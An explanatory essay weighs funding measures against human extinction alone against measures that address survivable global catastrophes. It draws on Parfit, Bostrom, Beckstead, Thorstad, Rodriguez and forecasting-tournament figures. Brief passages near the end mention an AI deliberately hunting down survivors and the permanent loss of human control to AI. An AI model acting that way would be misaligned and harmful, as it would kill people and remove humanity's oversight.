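# Reducing existential risk alone, compared with reducing catastrophic risk in general

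## What makes a catastrophe existential, and why some put it first

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across could cause one. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, and the term also refers to the hazards that could cause it, such as engineered diseases or a very large nuclear war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002, and a small field of research has since grown up around it, along with a dispute about priorities. Some measures do little except lower the chance of human extinction, and some people would fund these before measures that help in disasters of every size.

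Humanity would live through most large disasters. A survivable catastrophe kills hundreds of millions or billions of people but leaves survivors. The Black Death is about the nearest example in recorded history. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, put its toll at 75 to 200 million people, or 17 to 45% of everyone alive at the time. Europe recovered, but survival does not guarantee recovery, meaning the return of a technologically advanced civilization with good long-term prospects. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), pointed out that a catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild would still be existential. A catastrophe that seemed survivable at first might therefore turn out to be existential, and the people living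 through it might not know which it was for centuries.

Measures differ in the same way. An existential-only measure lowers existential risk but does little to prevent deaths in survivable catastrophes. For example, a sealed bunker with food for a few hundred people might keep the species going through a plague but would do nothing for the billions outside. A broad measure lowers the risk or the harm of catastrophes of many sizes, including existential ones. A vaccine factory is useful in a bad flu season, more useful in a pandemic that would otherwise kill a hundred million people, and perhaps decisive in one that would otherwise kill everybody.

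### A term to watch

Authors use "global catastrophic risk" for different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, that the term has no single crisp definition. One proposal sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at a tenth of the world's population, which is roughly eighty times as many deaths. Beckstead explains that Open Philanthropy used the phrase for anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, including extinction. Other researchers reserve it for mass deaths short of extinction.

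A 2022 US statute, quoted in Roger Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, limits the term "existential risk" to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines a "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that could significantly harm civilization or set it back. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept this distinction in the research organisation RAND's assessment for the US government. A permanent collapse with survivors would be existential on Bostrom's definition but only catastrophic under the statute.

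Even the stricter term, "existential catastrophe", has unclear boundaries. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) asks whether to judge an event by its actual results or by what one could expect at the time, and whether the thing lost is expected value or potential. The answers matter a lot for a collapse that leaves a few million survivors, but hardly at all for extinction.

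### The arithmetic of a single hazard

A little bookkeeping keeps the two sorts of disaster apart. Take any one hazard, say pandemics over the next century. Let p2 be the chance that it causes extinction, p1 the chance that it causes a survivable catastrophe, and q the chance that humanity never recovers from a survivable catastrophe once one has happened. The existential risk from the hazard is then

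p2 + q × p1.

Beckstead called mass-death events "level 1" and extinction events "level 2", and multiplied the chance of a level 1 event by the chance of failing to recover from it. In an invented example, the chance of a level 2 event is 0.05%, the chance of a level 1 event is 5%, and the chance of failing to recover is 1%. The total existential risk is then 0.1%, half of it from disasters that leave survivors. Halving only the chance of a level 2 event lowers the total to 0.075%. Halving the chances of both kinds of event lowers it to 0.05%, and also halves the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people.

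A third way to lower the sum is to lower q. A well-hidden store of seeds and technical manuals would save no lives during the catastrophe, but it might improve the odds of rebuilding. It is therefore also an existential-only measure, even though it would help only in disasters that humanity survives.

(The expression has a gap. A permanent worldwide tyranny could destroy most of humanity's potential while killing few people, and it is neither an extinction nor a survivable catastrophe. Where such outcomes matter, one has to add their probability to p2.)

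### Parfit's three outcomes

Arguments for putting extinction first usually start from a page in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but people disagree about which of the two differences is greater. Parfit supposed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war to be "very much greater".

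Some put existential catastrophes first because of how long humanity's future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. A catastrophe that killed everyone, rather than 99% of people, would prevent the rest of that history from happening.

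Parfit's comparison works only if the survivors of the 99% war recover. Farquhar and colleagues note in the Global Priorities Project report that Parfit seems to assume they will, and that this assumption may not be safe. If the survivors die out over a few generations, humanity loses the same billion years as in the 100% war, and the large difference between the two wars disappears. Parfit is therefore comparing extinction with a catastrophe whose q is at or near zero.

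### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom extended the same idea beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could sustain ten billion people around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. That is the cautious estimate. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

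Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do today could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. Losing a few decades of such a long future is trivial compared with a small change in the chance of having that future at all. One percentage point of a billion years is ten million years, so by his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. For a standard utilitarian (someone who wants the greatest total well-being, regardless of who has it or when), reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

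Bostrom later turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok: when acting for the general good, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The 2003 paper compared safety with speed, but its exchange rate can also be used to compare extinction with survivable disasters, because a catastrophe followed by full recovery only delays the far future. Suppose a war would kill most of humanity and set civilization back a thousand years. If reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, preventing that war for certain is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million. Anyone who accepts the premises will find it very hard to justify spending to prevent survivable catastrophes for their own sake.

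### What "extinction alone" has to assume

Several premises stand between "extinction is far worse" and "work on extinction alone", and one can accept the former while doubting the latter.

Putting existential risk first requires the value of the far future to outweigh everything else. Bostrom's argument counts each extra happy life in full, however many others there are, and does not discount lives for coming later, though he thinks both conditions can be relaxed a little without changing the result. It also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway, most of the argument no longer applies. Extinction would then shorten the six billion lives of 2003 by an average of perhaps forty years, a loss that Bostrom placed in the same broad range as world poverty and disease. He adds that living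 people might last long enough to enjoy an interstellar future, in which case they would lose far more than forty years. Without that possibility, a war that kills 99% of people is very nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, and the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war, the reverse of Parfit's conclusion.

The case for putting existential risk first rests on the premise that recovery from a survivable catastrophe is close to certain and complete, so that q is roughly zero and the expression above reduces to p2. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this premise in a passage that Beckstead quotes. He argued that humans are smart and adaptable, and that enough of them could already survive a nuclear war, a supervolcano or most asteroid strikes in stocked bunkers. But q is multiplied by p1, which is much larger than p2 for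 nearly every hazard. If a survivable catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as extinction, a q of 1% makes the two terms equal. The size of q is a matter of guesswork, and a foundation had to guess it when choosing what to fund.

The case for putting existential risk first also depends on the premise that the future will be, roughly, either very good or nearly worthless, and that we can improve it only by avoiding the nearly worthless outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this premise Dichotomy and rejects it.

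Maxipok ranks measures by how far they lower existential risk, so a measure does not rank higher for being useless in smaller disasters. If catching outbreaks early lowers both p1 and p2, and does so more cheaply than building bunkers, someone who cares only about extinction should still choose the broad measure. Justifying existential-only work requires the further claim that it reduces existential risk more per dollar than the best broad measure does. That claim depends on the particular hazards and measures, and estimates of how large the future could be cannot settle it.

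### Thorstad's constant-risk result

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts almost all of Bostrom's moral outlook for the sake of argument, but disputes the arithmetic. His paper *High risk, low reward* challenges a pair of beliefs that are often held together: that existential risk this century is very high (say, 20%), and that reducing it has astronomical value.

The derivation is short. Let every century carry the same risk r of extinction, and let every century that humanity survives be worth v. If humanity gets through this century, it collects v. It then has a chance of 1 − r of collecting v for the next century, a chance of (1 − r)² of collecting it for the century after, and so on forever. The sum of that series is v/r, which is what surviving this century is worth. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later centuries as they were. The chance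 of survival goes up by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The r cancels, so the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk gives the present generation more danger to remove but leaves a shorter expected future afterward, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% has the same value as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only v, one extra century's worth of human life, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but far less than the lives of 10^23 people.

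Thorstad loosens the assumptions in several ways. If one counts percentage points instead of fractions, a cut of f is worth f × v/r, so pessimism about risk now lowers the value of the work. If the value of each century grows steadily (v, 2v, 3v), a fractional cut is also worth f × v/r. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains half a century's worth of value at a risk of 20%, and fifty centuries' worth at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5 centuries' worth at 20% and almost 50,000 at 0.2%. These models do give very large values, but only when risk is low. If an action could instead lower the risk in every future century at once, then at 20% per century a permanent cut of a tenth would be worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths only forty-five centuries.

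At a constant 20% risk per century, extinction now would destroy an expected five centuries' worth of value, whereas Parfit had a billion years in mind. Suppose the 99% war is followed by three centuries of rebuilding that count for nothing, with the same risk of extinction in each. If v is the value of one century, the war destroys v + 0.8v + 0.64v, or 2.44 centuries' worth, and going from the war to extinction destroys another 2.56. Parfit's two gaps, from peace to the 99% war and from that war to extinction, are then nearly equal. If rebuilding takes four centuries, the first gap is larger, as Parfit's "most people" thought. So for someone who believes in a high and constant risk, broad measures look far better than they do on Bostrom's figures.

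Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to a well-known 2013 estimate by Bostrom. If the Earth can support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, then lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The cut is larger than it sounds because it applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in ten million centuries. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to lower the risk per century to between one and two in a million. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than many people who worry about extinction estimate for this century. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disputes these corrections in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

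Thorstad's result concerns the value of prevention, and *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model with a similar effect on people's motives. In the model, parents can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but nobody can hedge against the extinction of the species. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient and weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

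### The reply that the danger will pass

The obvious thing to question is the constant r. Perhaps the present is a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan: a few dangerous centuries between the invention of world-ending technology and the ability to manage it. Thorstad works this case out as well. Let the risk be r for N centuries, this one included, and then fall for good to a much lower level. Write V for the value of the safe future that follows. Nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then comes from one term:

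f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V.

The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Humanity reaches the future after the danger, worth V, only if it also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. If the risk after the danger is a constant s per century, V is v(1 − s)/s, which is very large when s is small. The figures below are Thorstad's, in units of the value of one century. They assume a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period and a cut of one tenth in this century's risk.

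| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply works, then, only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on survival, while the second has practically no chance of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left. The formula also restores the common-sense view, which the constant-risk model rejected, that a higher risk makes the work more valuable, as long as r is below 1/N. If there are two perilous centuries, the pessimist is therefore right to feel urgency as long as r is below one half.

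Sagan hoped that wisdom would bring the risk down that far, but Thorstad finds this argument thin. If nations united, for instance, each would weigh the safety of all humanity instead of only its own citizens, but several countries already hold at least a twentieth of the world's people, so their concern could grow at most twentyfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that societies should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also objects that the result requires societies to spend optimally on safety, which every country would rather leave to the others. The paper leaves aside the argument that advanced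 AI could end the perilous period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. That is a large omission for pessimists who expect such AI within decades.

Treating r as constant is also a substantive assumption. Humanity has lasted about two thousand centuries, which would have been almost impossible at a risk of 20% per century, so anyone who thinks the risk is 20% now must also think it has risen. Some dangers also come mainly from a transition that humanity goes through once. If the danger lies in the first deployment of some technology, it makes no sense to extend it as a rate over the next million years.

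The reply also doesn't require the time of perils to be likely. In an online discussion, Thorstad granted that even a one in a million chance of a strong version would, on many assumptions, bring back astronomical value. But the version would have to be very strong. If the values in the formula stay at a 20% risk, two perilous centuries and a cut of one tenth, and the result is multiplied by one in a million, it reaches the value of a single century only if the later risk is below about two in a hundred million per century, or if later centuries are worth far more than this one. Some people accept bets on a tiny chance of nearly limitless value. Others take such a bet as a sign that something has gone wrong with the reasoning, and they will want a measure to do some good in the likelier cases too.

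### The test for each case

Since so much depends on q and on the far future, it helps to ask what a proposed measure does for people in a catastrophe that humanity survives. The vaccine factory saves many of them. The bunker saves its few hundred occupants. The store of seeds and manuals saves nobody at the time but may help their great-grandchildren. That benefit works through q, so it counts even for someone who follows maxipok strictly. Everyone else also counts the deaths a measure prevents, including people who hold a person-affecting view, expect a high risk in every century to come, or distrust arguments about the distant future. If a measure does nothing for the people in a survivable catastrophe, the case for it depends entirely on how much existential risk it removes and how much the far future is worth.

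## A foundation's decision to work on survivable catastrophes too

The Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. By the summer of 2015, its focus areas included global catastrophic risks such as pandemics, advanced AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Beckstead's essay explained why the foundation decided not to limit its spending to the versions of these disasters that could kill everyone.

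His level 1 events (hundreds of millions of deaths) and level 2 events (extinction) are each a continuous chain of events, so if a plague kills most people and the famine that follows kills the rest, the whole sequence is one level 2 event. If the survivors of the plague rebuild badly and an asteroid kills their descendants three centuries later, the plague was a level 1 event from which humanity failed to recover.

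Beckstead contrasts two schools of thought. Supporters of a "level 2 focus", which he associates with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put nearly all their effort into extinction events (level 2). Supporters of a "dual focus" also work on survivable catastrophes (level 1), because they think these threaten humanity's long-term potential about as much. Both schools want to protect the long-term future, and neither considers the deaths in a level 1 event the main reason to prevent it.

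### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead accepts the central premise of the case for working on extinction alone, that whether civilization eventually realizes a large share of its potential matters more than anything else. But he notes that for every hazard he knows of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, a level 1 event is much more likely than a level 2 event, and he expects most people in the other school to agree. For example, many kinds of nuclear war could wreck global civilization, but extinction would probably require an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia, followed by a nuclear winter that nobody survived.

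The schools disagree at the next step. Beckstead guesses that recovery from a level 1 event is "significantly more likely than not", but he gives failure a real, though highly uncertain, probability. He multiplies that probability by the chance of a level 1 event and gets a risk roughly similar to that from outright extinction events. So for pandemics, nuclear weapons, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, he sees no clear case for working on extinction alone. He says the foundation might change its approach substantially if he and his colleagues changed their minds about this calculation.

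Beckstead doubts recovery mainly because we don't understand what caused past progress. Science, technology, incomes and tolerance have made unprecedented advances over the last few centuries, and historians disagree about why. David Christian, one of the historians he consulted, thought that some form of industrialization was inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations, and pointed to four regions of the world that had little contact and developed along similar lines. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that progress depended on a peculiar scientific culture that arose in Europe, without which nobody would have invented antibiotics or digital computers. A wrecked civilization would probably recover if Christian is right, but might never do so if Mokyr is. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose keeper has hardly ever grown one. Even if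 it survives the loss of 40% of its branches, the keeper can't be confident that it will still become a great redwood.

### How much hangs on q

The conclusion is sensitive to q, the fraction of survivable catastrophes from which humanity fails to recover. As an invented example, suppose that over the next century the chance of a survivable catastrophe (p1) is 5% and the chance of an extinction event (p2) is 0.1%. If q is 2%, survivable catastrophes contribute an existential risk of 2% × 5% = 0.1%, as much as extinction events do. If q is 10%, they contribute 0.5%, five times as much as extinction events. If q is 0.1%, they contribute a twentieth as much, and the level 2 school is right. The two contributions are equal when q = p2/p1.

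Nobody knows q, but a person who is unsure about it can't treat it as zero. Since the contribution is proportional to q, they should use the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. Someone who gives even odds to 0.1% and 10% should use about 5%, and survivable catastrophes then contribute two and a half times as much as extinction events. This is how Beckstead can reach his conclusion without knowing q. But p2 should be averaged in the same way, and a modest chance that some new weapon makes extinction thirty times more likely than it looks would make extinction events the larger contributor.

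Even if a foundation knew q, it would still need to know how much existential risk its money could remove in each area. With q still at 10%, survivable catastrophes account for five-sixths of the total risk. Suppose a given sum could either halve the chance of an extinction event or cut the chance of a survivable catastrophe by a twentieth. The first option removes 0.05 percentage points of existential risk. The second lowers p1 by 0.25 points, which, multiplied by q, removes only 0.025 points of existential risk. The money would therefore do more good if spent on extinction events, even though they are the smaller source of risk. A third option, a store of manuals and seeds that lowered q from 10% to 9%, would also remove 0.05 points.

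Beckstead mentions practical considerations that might favour the dual focus, such as greater public support for preventing level 1 events and the greater ease of planning for them, but leaves them out of his argument. Public support could also weaken the case for a foundation to work on these events, because governments that see the point of preventing a disaster may have already taken the cheap measures.

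Some measures reduce the risk of both survivable catastrophes and extinction. In the forecasts behind PAX sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert thought that a crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states, and secure against cyberattack, could cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range predictions) said 15%. Preventing a nuclear war also prevents any extinction it might have caused, so a funder with this option may not need to choose between reducing existential risk alone and reducing catastrophic risk in general.

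### Ways of failing to recover

Several of the failures that worry Beckstead begin with the loss of scientific culture. Science depends on researchers with skills they can't fully write down, students who learn from them directly, and institutions that pay for the work. These are concentrated in fairly few places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall scientific progress for decades or end it.

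Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity would never reach most of its potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that this definition classes a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major new technology with extinction in a nuclear war. A reader who would be content with such a future should use a lower q than Beckstead does, even if they agree with Beckstead on every fact.

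A long stall also leaves time for a second disaster. Natural hazards would add little risk unless the stall were very long. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from non-human causes was 0.0043% by 2100. At that rate, the risk would be about 0.3% over five thousand years of rebuilding and would take a hundred thousand years to reach 5%. Weapons could add more. Beckstead points out that people can keep using and spreading existing inventions after they stop making new ones, so a weakened society might still have its predecessor's arsenals or engineered pathogens.

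If the survivors burned the remaining accessible fossil fuels before finding a replacement, later generations might be unable to repeat the Industrial Revolution. The video channel A Happier World, summarizing a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, is generally optimistic about recovery but says that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize again without easily accessible coal.

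Unlike the others, authoritarian rule doesn't require a collapse. A war that killed 300 million people but left most factories standing could still shift power away from open societies. Beckstead fears that an authoritarian regime might then use advanced technology to stay in power permanently, or that states might return to large secret weapons programmes like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of researchers. He also expects less careful people to make worse decisions about dangerous technologies. Even if output and population recovered to their old levels in such a world, humanity would still have lost most of its potential.

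### Past disasters

Past societies have varied widely in how well they recovered from catastrophes. A Happier World recounts that Europe's population returned to its earlier level about two centuries after the Black Death, with little harm to the continent's technological and economic development. In Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings, a bank reopened within days and the population recovered within a decade. Rome's population did not surpass its ancient peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the city's decline. The Bronze Age collapse, between about 1200 and 1150 BC, brought down the Mycenaean Greeks and the Hittites for reasons that historians still dispute.

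None of these cases was a global collapse. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and other cities kept their crafts and books while Rome shrank. The Black Death comes closest, but its toll is uncertain. A Happier World estimates that it killed about a tenth of humanity, well below Beckstead's range. Beckstead adds that it struck before modern progress began, so there was less for it to disrupt. The 1918 flu and the two world wars came after that progress began, but each killed 5% of the world's population or less. History is therefore evidence against the idea that any large disaster would end civilization, but it provides little evidence about a disaster that kills half of humanity.

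### How many survivors are enough

In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government systems failing together for more than six months. She worked through three cases.

In the mildest of Rodriguez's three cases, a pandemic kills half the world's people but leaves buildings and the climate intact. She doubts that civilization would collapse with four billion people left. If it did, she expects survivors to live for between a year and a decade on what remained in shops, warehouses and fresh water sources, and tens of millions to last indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming today. She calls extinction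 in this case "exceedingly unlikely". In the second case, 90% die, infrastructure is in ruins and the climate cools sharply, as after a nuclear war. The 800 million survivors would need to get through at most a decade without normal harvests, and she calls extinction "very unlikely". In the third case, 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people, and she calls extinction "fairly unlikely". She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

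Her confidence depends largely on the number of separate groups. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, but this assumes that even a group of 100,000 people is almost certain to die out.

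Rodriguez acknowledges that the argument's weak point is its assumption that the groups' chances of survival are independent. If there is even a 1% chance of something that kills every group for the same reason, such as a pathogen that persists in animals everywhere, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, however many groups there are. She also notes, as evidence against her view, that well-equipped European expeditions starved in the Arctic, Australia and Florida because they lacked the local people's knowledge of how to live there.

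Luisa Rodriguez's work is the most detailed on the question, though little other work exists. The interviewers in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggest that she may have spent more time on it than anyone else. Yet she spent only five to ten hours on the section about surviving without food, water and power systems, drawing on popular books, newspaper articles and conversations with experts.

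Rodriguez's analysis also covers only a small part of q. She set aside second catastrophes, centuries of stagnation and lasting tyranny. Extinction within a generation would arguably be part of the same continuous chain of events as the original disaster, in which case Beckstead would call it a level 2 event. So Rodriguez gives good reason to think that p2 is small for most hazards, but the level 2 school also has to claim that the survivors' descendants would do well.

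The evidence on that claim is mainly expert judgment. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a reply to A Happier World that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since these might be much worse for further progress than today's.

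*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible, since a collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable. It adds that a recoverable collapse could occur alongside another existential outcome, such as the permanent loss of human control, and that any estimate of the chance of recovery must specify what has already happened. This matters because a disaster can kill hundreds of millions of people without causing a collapse. If one survivable catastrophe in ten led to a collapse, and one collapse in ten were permanent, q would be 1%, plus whatever one adds for bad political outcomes that don't require a collapse.

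### Collapsing more than once

A civilization that recovers will regain the technology that can destroy it, so one recovery may not be the end of the matter. In a simple model, each technological civilization has a chance s of reaching lasting safety, a chance e of going extinct, and a chance c of collapsing and starting again, with s + e + c = 1. If the odds are the same every time, the chance of eventually reaching safety is

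s + cs + c²s + … = s/(1 − c) = s/(s + e).

A civilization that has just collapsed has the same chance of succeeding as one making its first attempt. So if rebuilding is certain and carries no extra danger, collapse only causes delay, however often it happens, and q is zero.

In this model, a collapse does harm if it worsens the odds for later civilizations. Suppose the first civilization has a 60% chance of reaching safety, a 20% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of collapse. Every later civilization has poorer resources, and its chances are 30%, 20% and 50%. After a collapse, the chance of eventual success is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Before it, the chance is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 72%. A collapse therefore removes a sixth of humanity's chance of eventual success, even though the survivors always rebuild. Someone who considered only whether humanity would recover would set q at zero, but the loss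 is the same as if q were about 17%.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates invented future civilizations over a thousand years, and its results suggest that resources could matter this much. In one scenario prone to collapse, a civilization that regains 15% or less of its resources after each fall quickly exhausts them and goes through three cycles of collapse and recovery. With a higher fraction, it goes through two cycles, with longer periods of growth between them. The scenario's standard settings are close to that 15% boundary, so a modest change in the fraction regained could alter a civilization's whole course. The parameters are modeling choices, and the results don't show how likely any of this is. They do show that "humanity would bounce back" is too coarse a premise for a funding decision.

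### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

The argument also depends on the ratio of p2 to p1, for which there are forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

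Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, lists the forecasts by hazard. The last column below gives the value of q, calculated from these forecasts, at which survivable catastrophes would contribute as much existential risk as extinction events. The catastrophe forecasts include extinctions, so the calculation subtracts these first. The result is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

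| Hazard, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (superforecasters) | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Non-human causes (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 33% |
| All hazards (superforecasters) | 9.05% | 1% | 12% |
| All hazards (experts) | 20% | 6% | 43% |

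If humanity would fail to recover from one in fifty survivable pandemics and nuclear wars, then on these figures they make up more of the existential risk than those that would kill everyone outright. That supports Beckstead's argument for the hazards to which he applied it. For all hazards together, the share without recovery would have to be much higher, because AI accounts for so much of the extinction risk. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* offers a likely explanation, which is that people in bunkers, on remote islands and in isolated tribes would probably survive a nuclear war or a plague, but an AI could deliberately hunt them down.

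The forecasters' spending priorities did not always match their estimates of total risk. Hadshar reports that superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, yet gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. In the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear risk the largest share of $50 billion when asked to imagine that nobody was spending anything on prevention. They may have thought that existing efforts neglected AI.

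There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the 5,000 threshold is so low that 8,000 scattered survivors would count as humanity living on, although Rodriguez thinks they would more likely than not die out. Second, estimates of p2 differ widely. For nuclear war, a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute gives estimates from 0.005% to 0.1% over roughly a century, all of which would still keep the break-even q below 3%. For engineered pandemics, the superforecasters gave 0.01%, while the philosopher Toby Ord gave 3.3% for an existential catastrophe over a slightly longer period. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because although Ord's figure includes collapses without recovery, it is four times the chance the superforecasters gave to any catastrophe from engineered pathogens.

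*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did little to close such gaps, with neither experts nor superforecasters materially changing their views. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions with known answers and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so the results do not yet show which group to believe about it.

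More recent forecasts are less useful for this comparison because few cover both catastrophe and extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, had no question about extinction. Its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts surveyed in 2022, a different panel, gave 0.35% and 5%.

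*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that. The remaining two points are about twenty times the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear, biological and natural extinction combined, and using them would substantially raise the break-even q for those hazards.

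A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* has drawn the same distinction without percentages. It saw the potential for extinction by 2100 in only two of its 17 threats, according to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026). Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, names the two as nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, and lists climate breakdown as an extinction risk in later centuries. Pandemics are on the commission's list but are not one of these two. The ratio of two to 17 is weak evidence about p2/p1, because the list also includes obesity, child malnutrition and bad education, which are not level 1 events.

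### Smaller disasters as warnings

A survivable catastrophe might also do some good by frightening people into preparing for worse ones. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% existential risk over the coming centuries, and that a terrible but survivable pandemic would prompt reforms that cut it to 18%. If q is 2%, the chance of a good future goes from 80% to 0.98 × 82%, or just over 80%. The reforms then offset the damage to humanity's prospects, and the level 2 school could ignore such pandemics after all. If q is 10%, the chance falls to about 74%, and the reforms don't come close to making up for the harm.

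Beckstead replies that people learn narrow lessons. Advocates of better biosecurity often cite the 1918 flu, but hardly anyone treats it as a reason to worry about nuclear weapons. A level 1 event would therefore be an extremely harmful way to prepare for a level 2 event of the same type. He admits that he can't formally justify his overall judgment that the harm outweighs such benefits.

A much less deadly disaster could provide the same warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity. If these smaller events can teach people the same lesson, there is even less reason to count a level 1 event's educational value in its favour.

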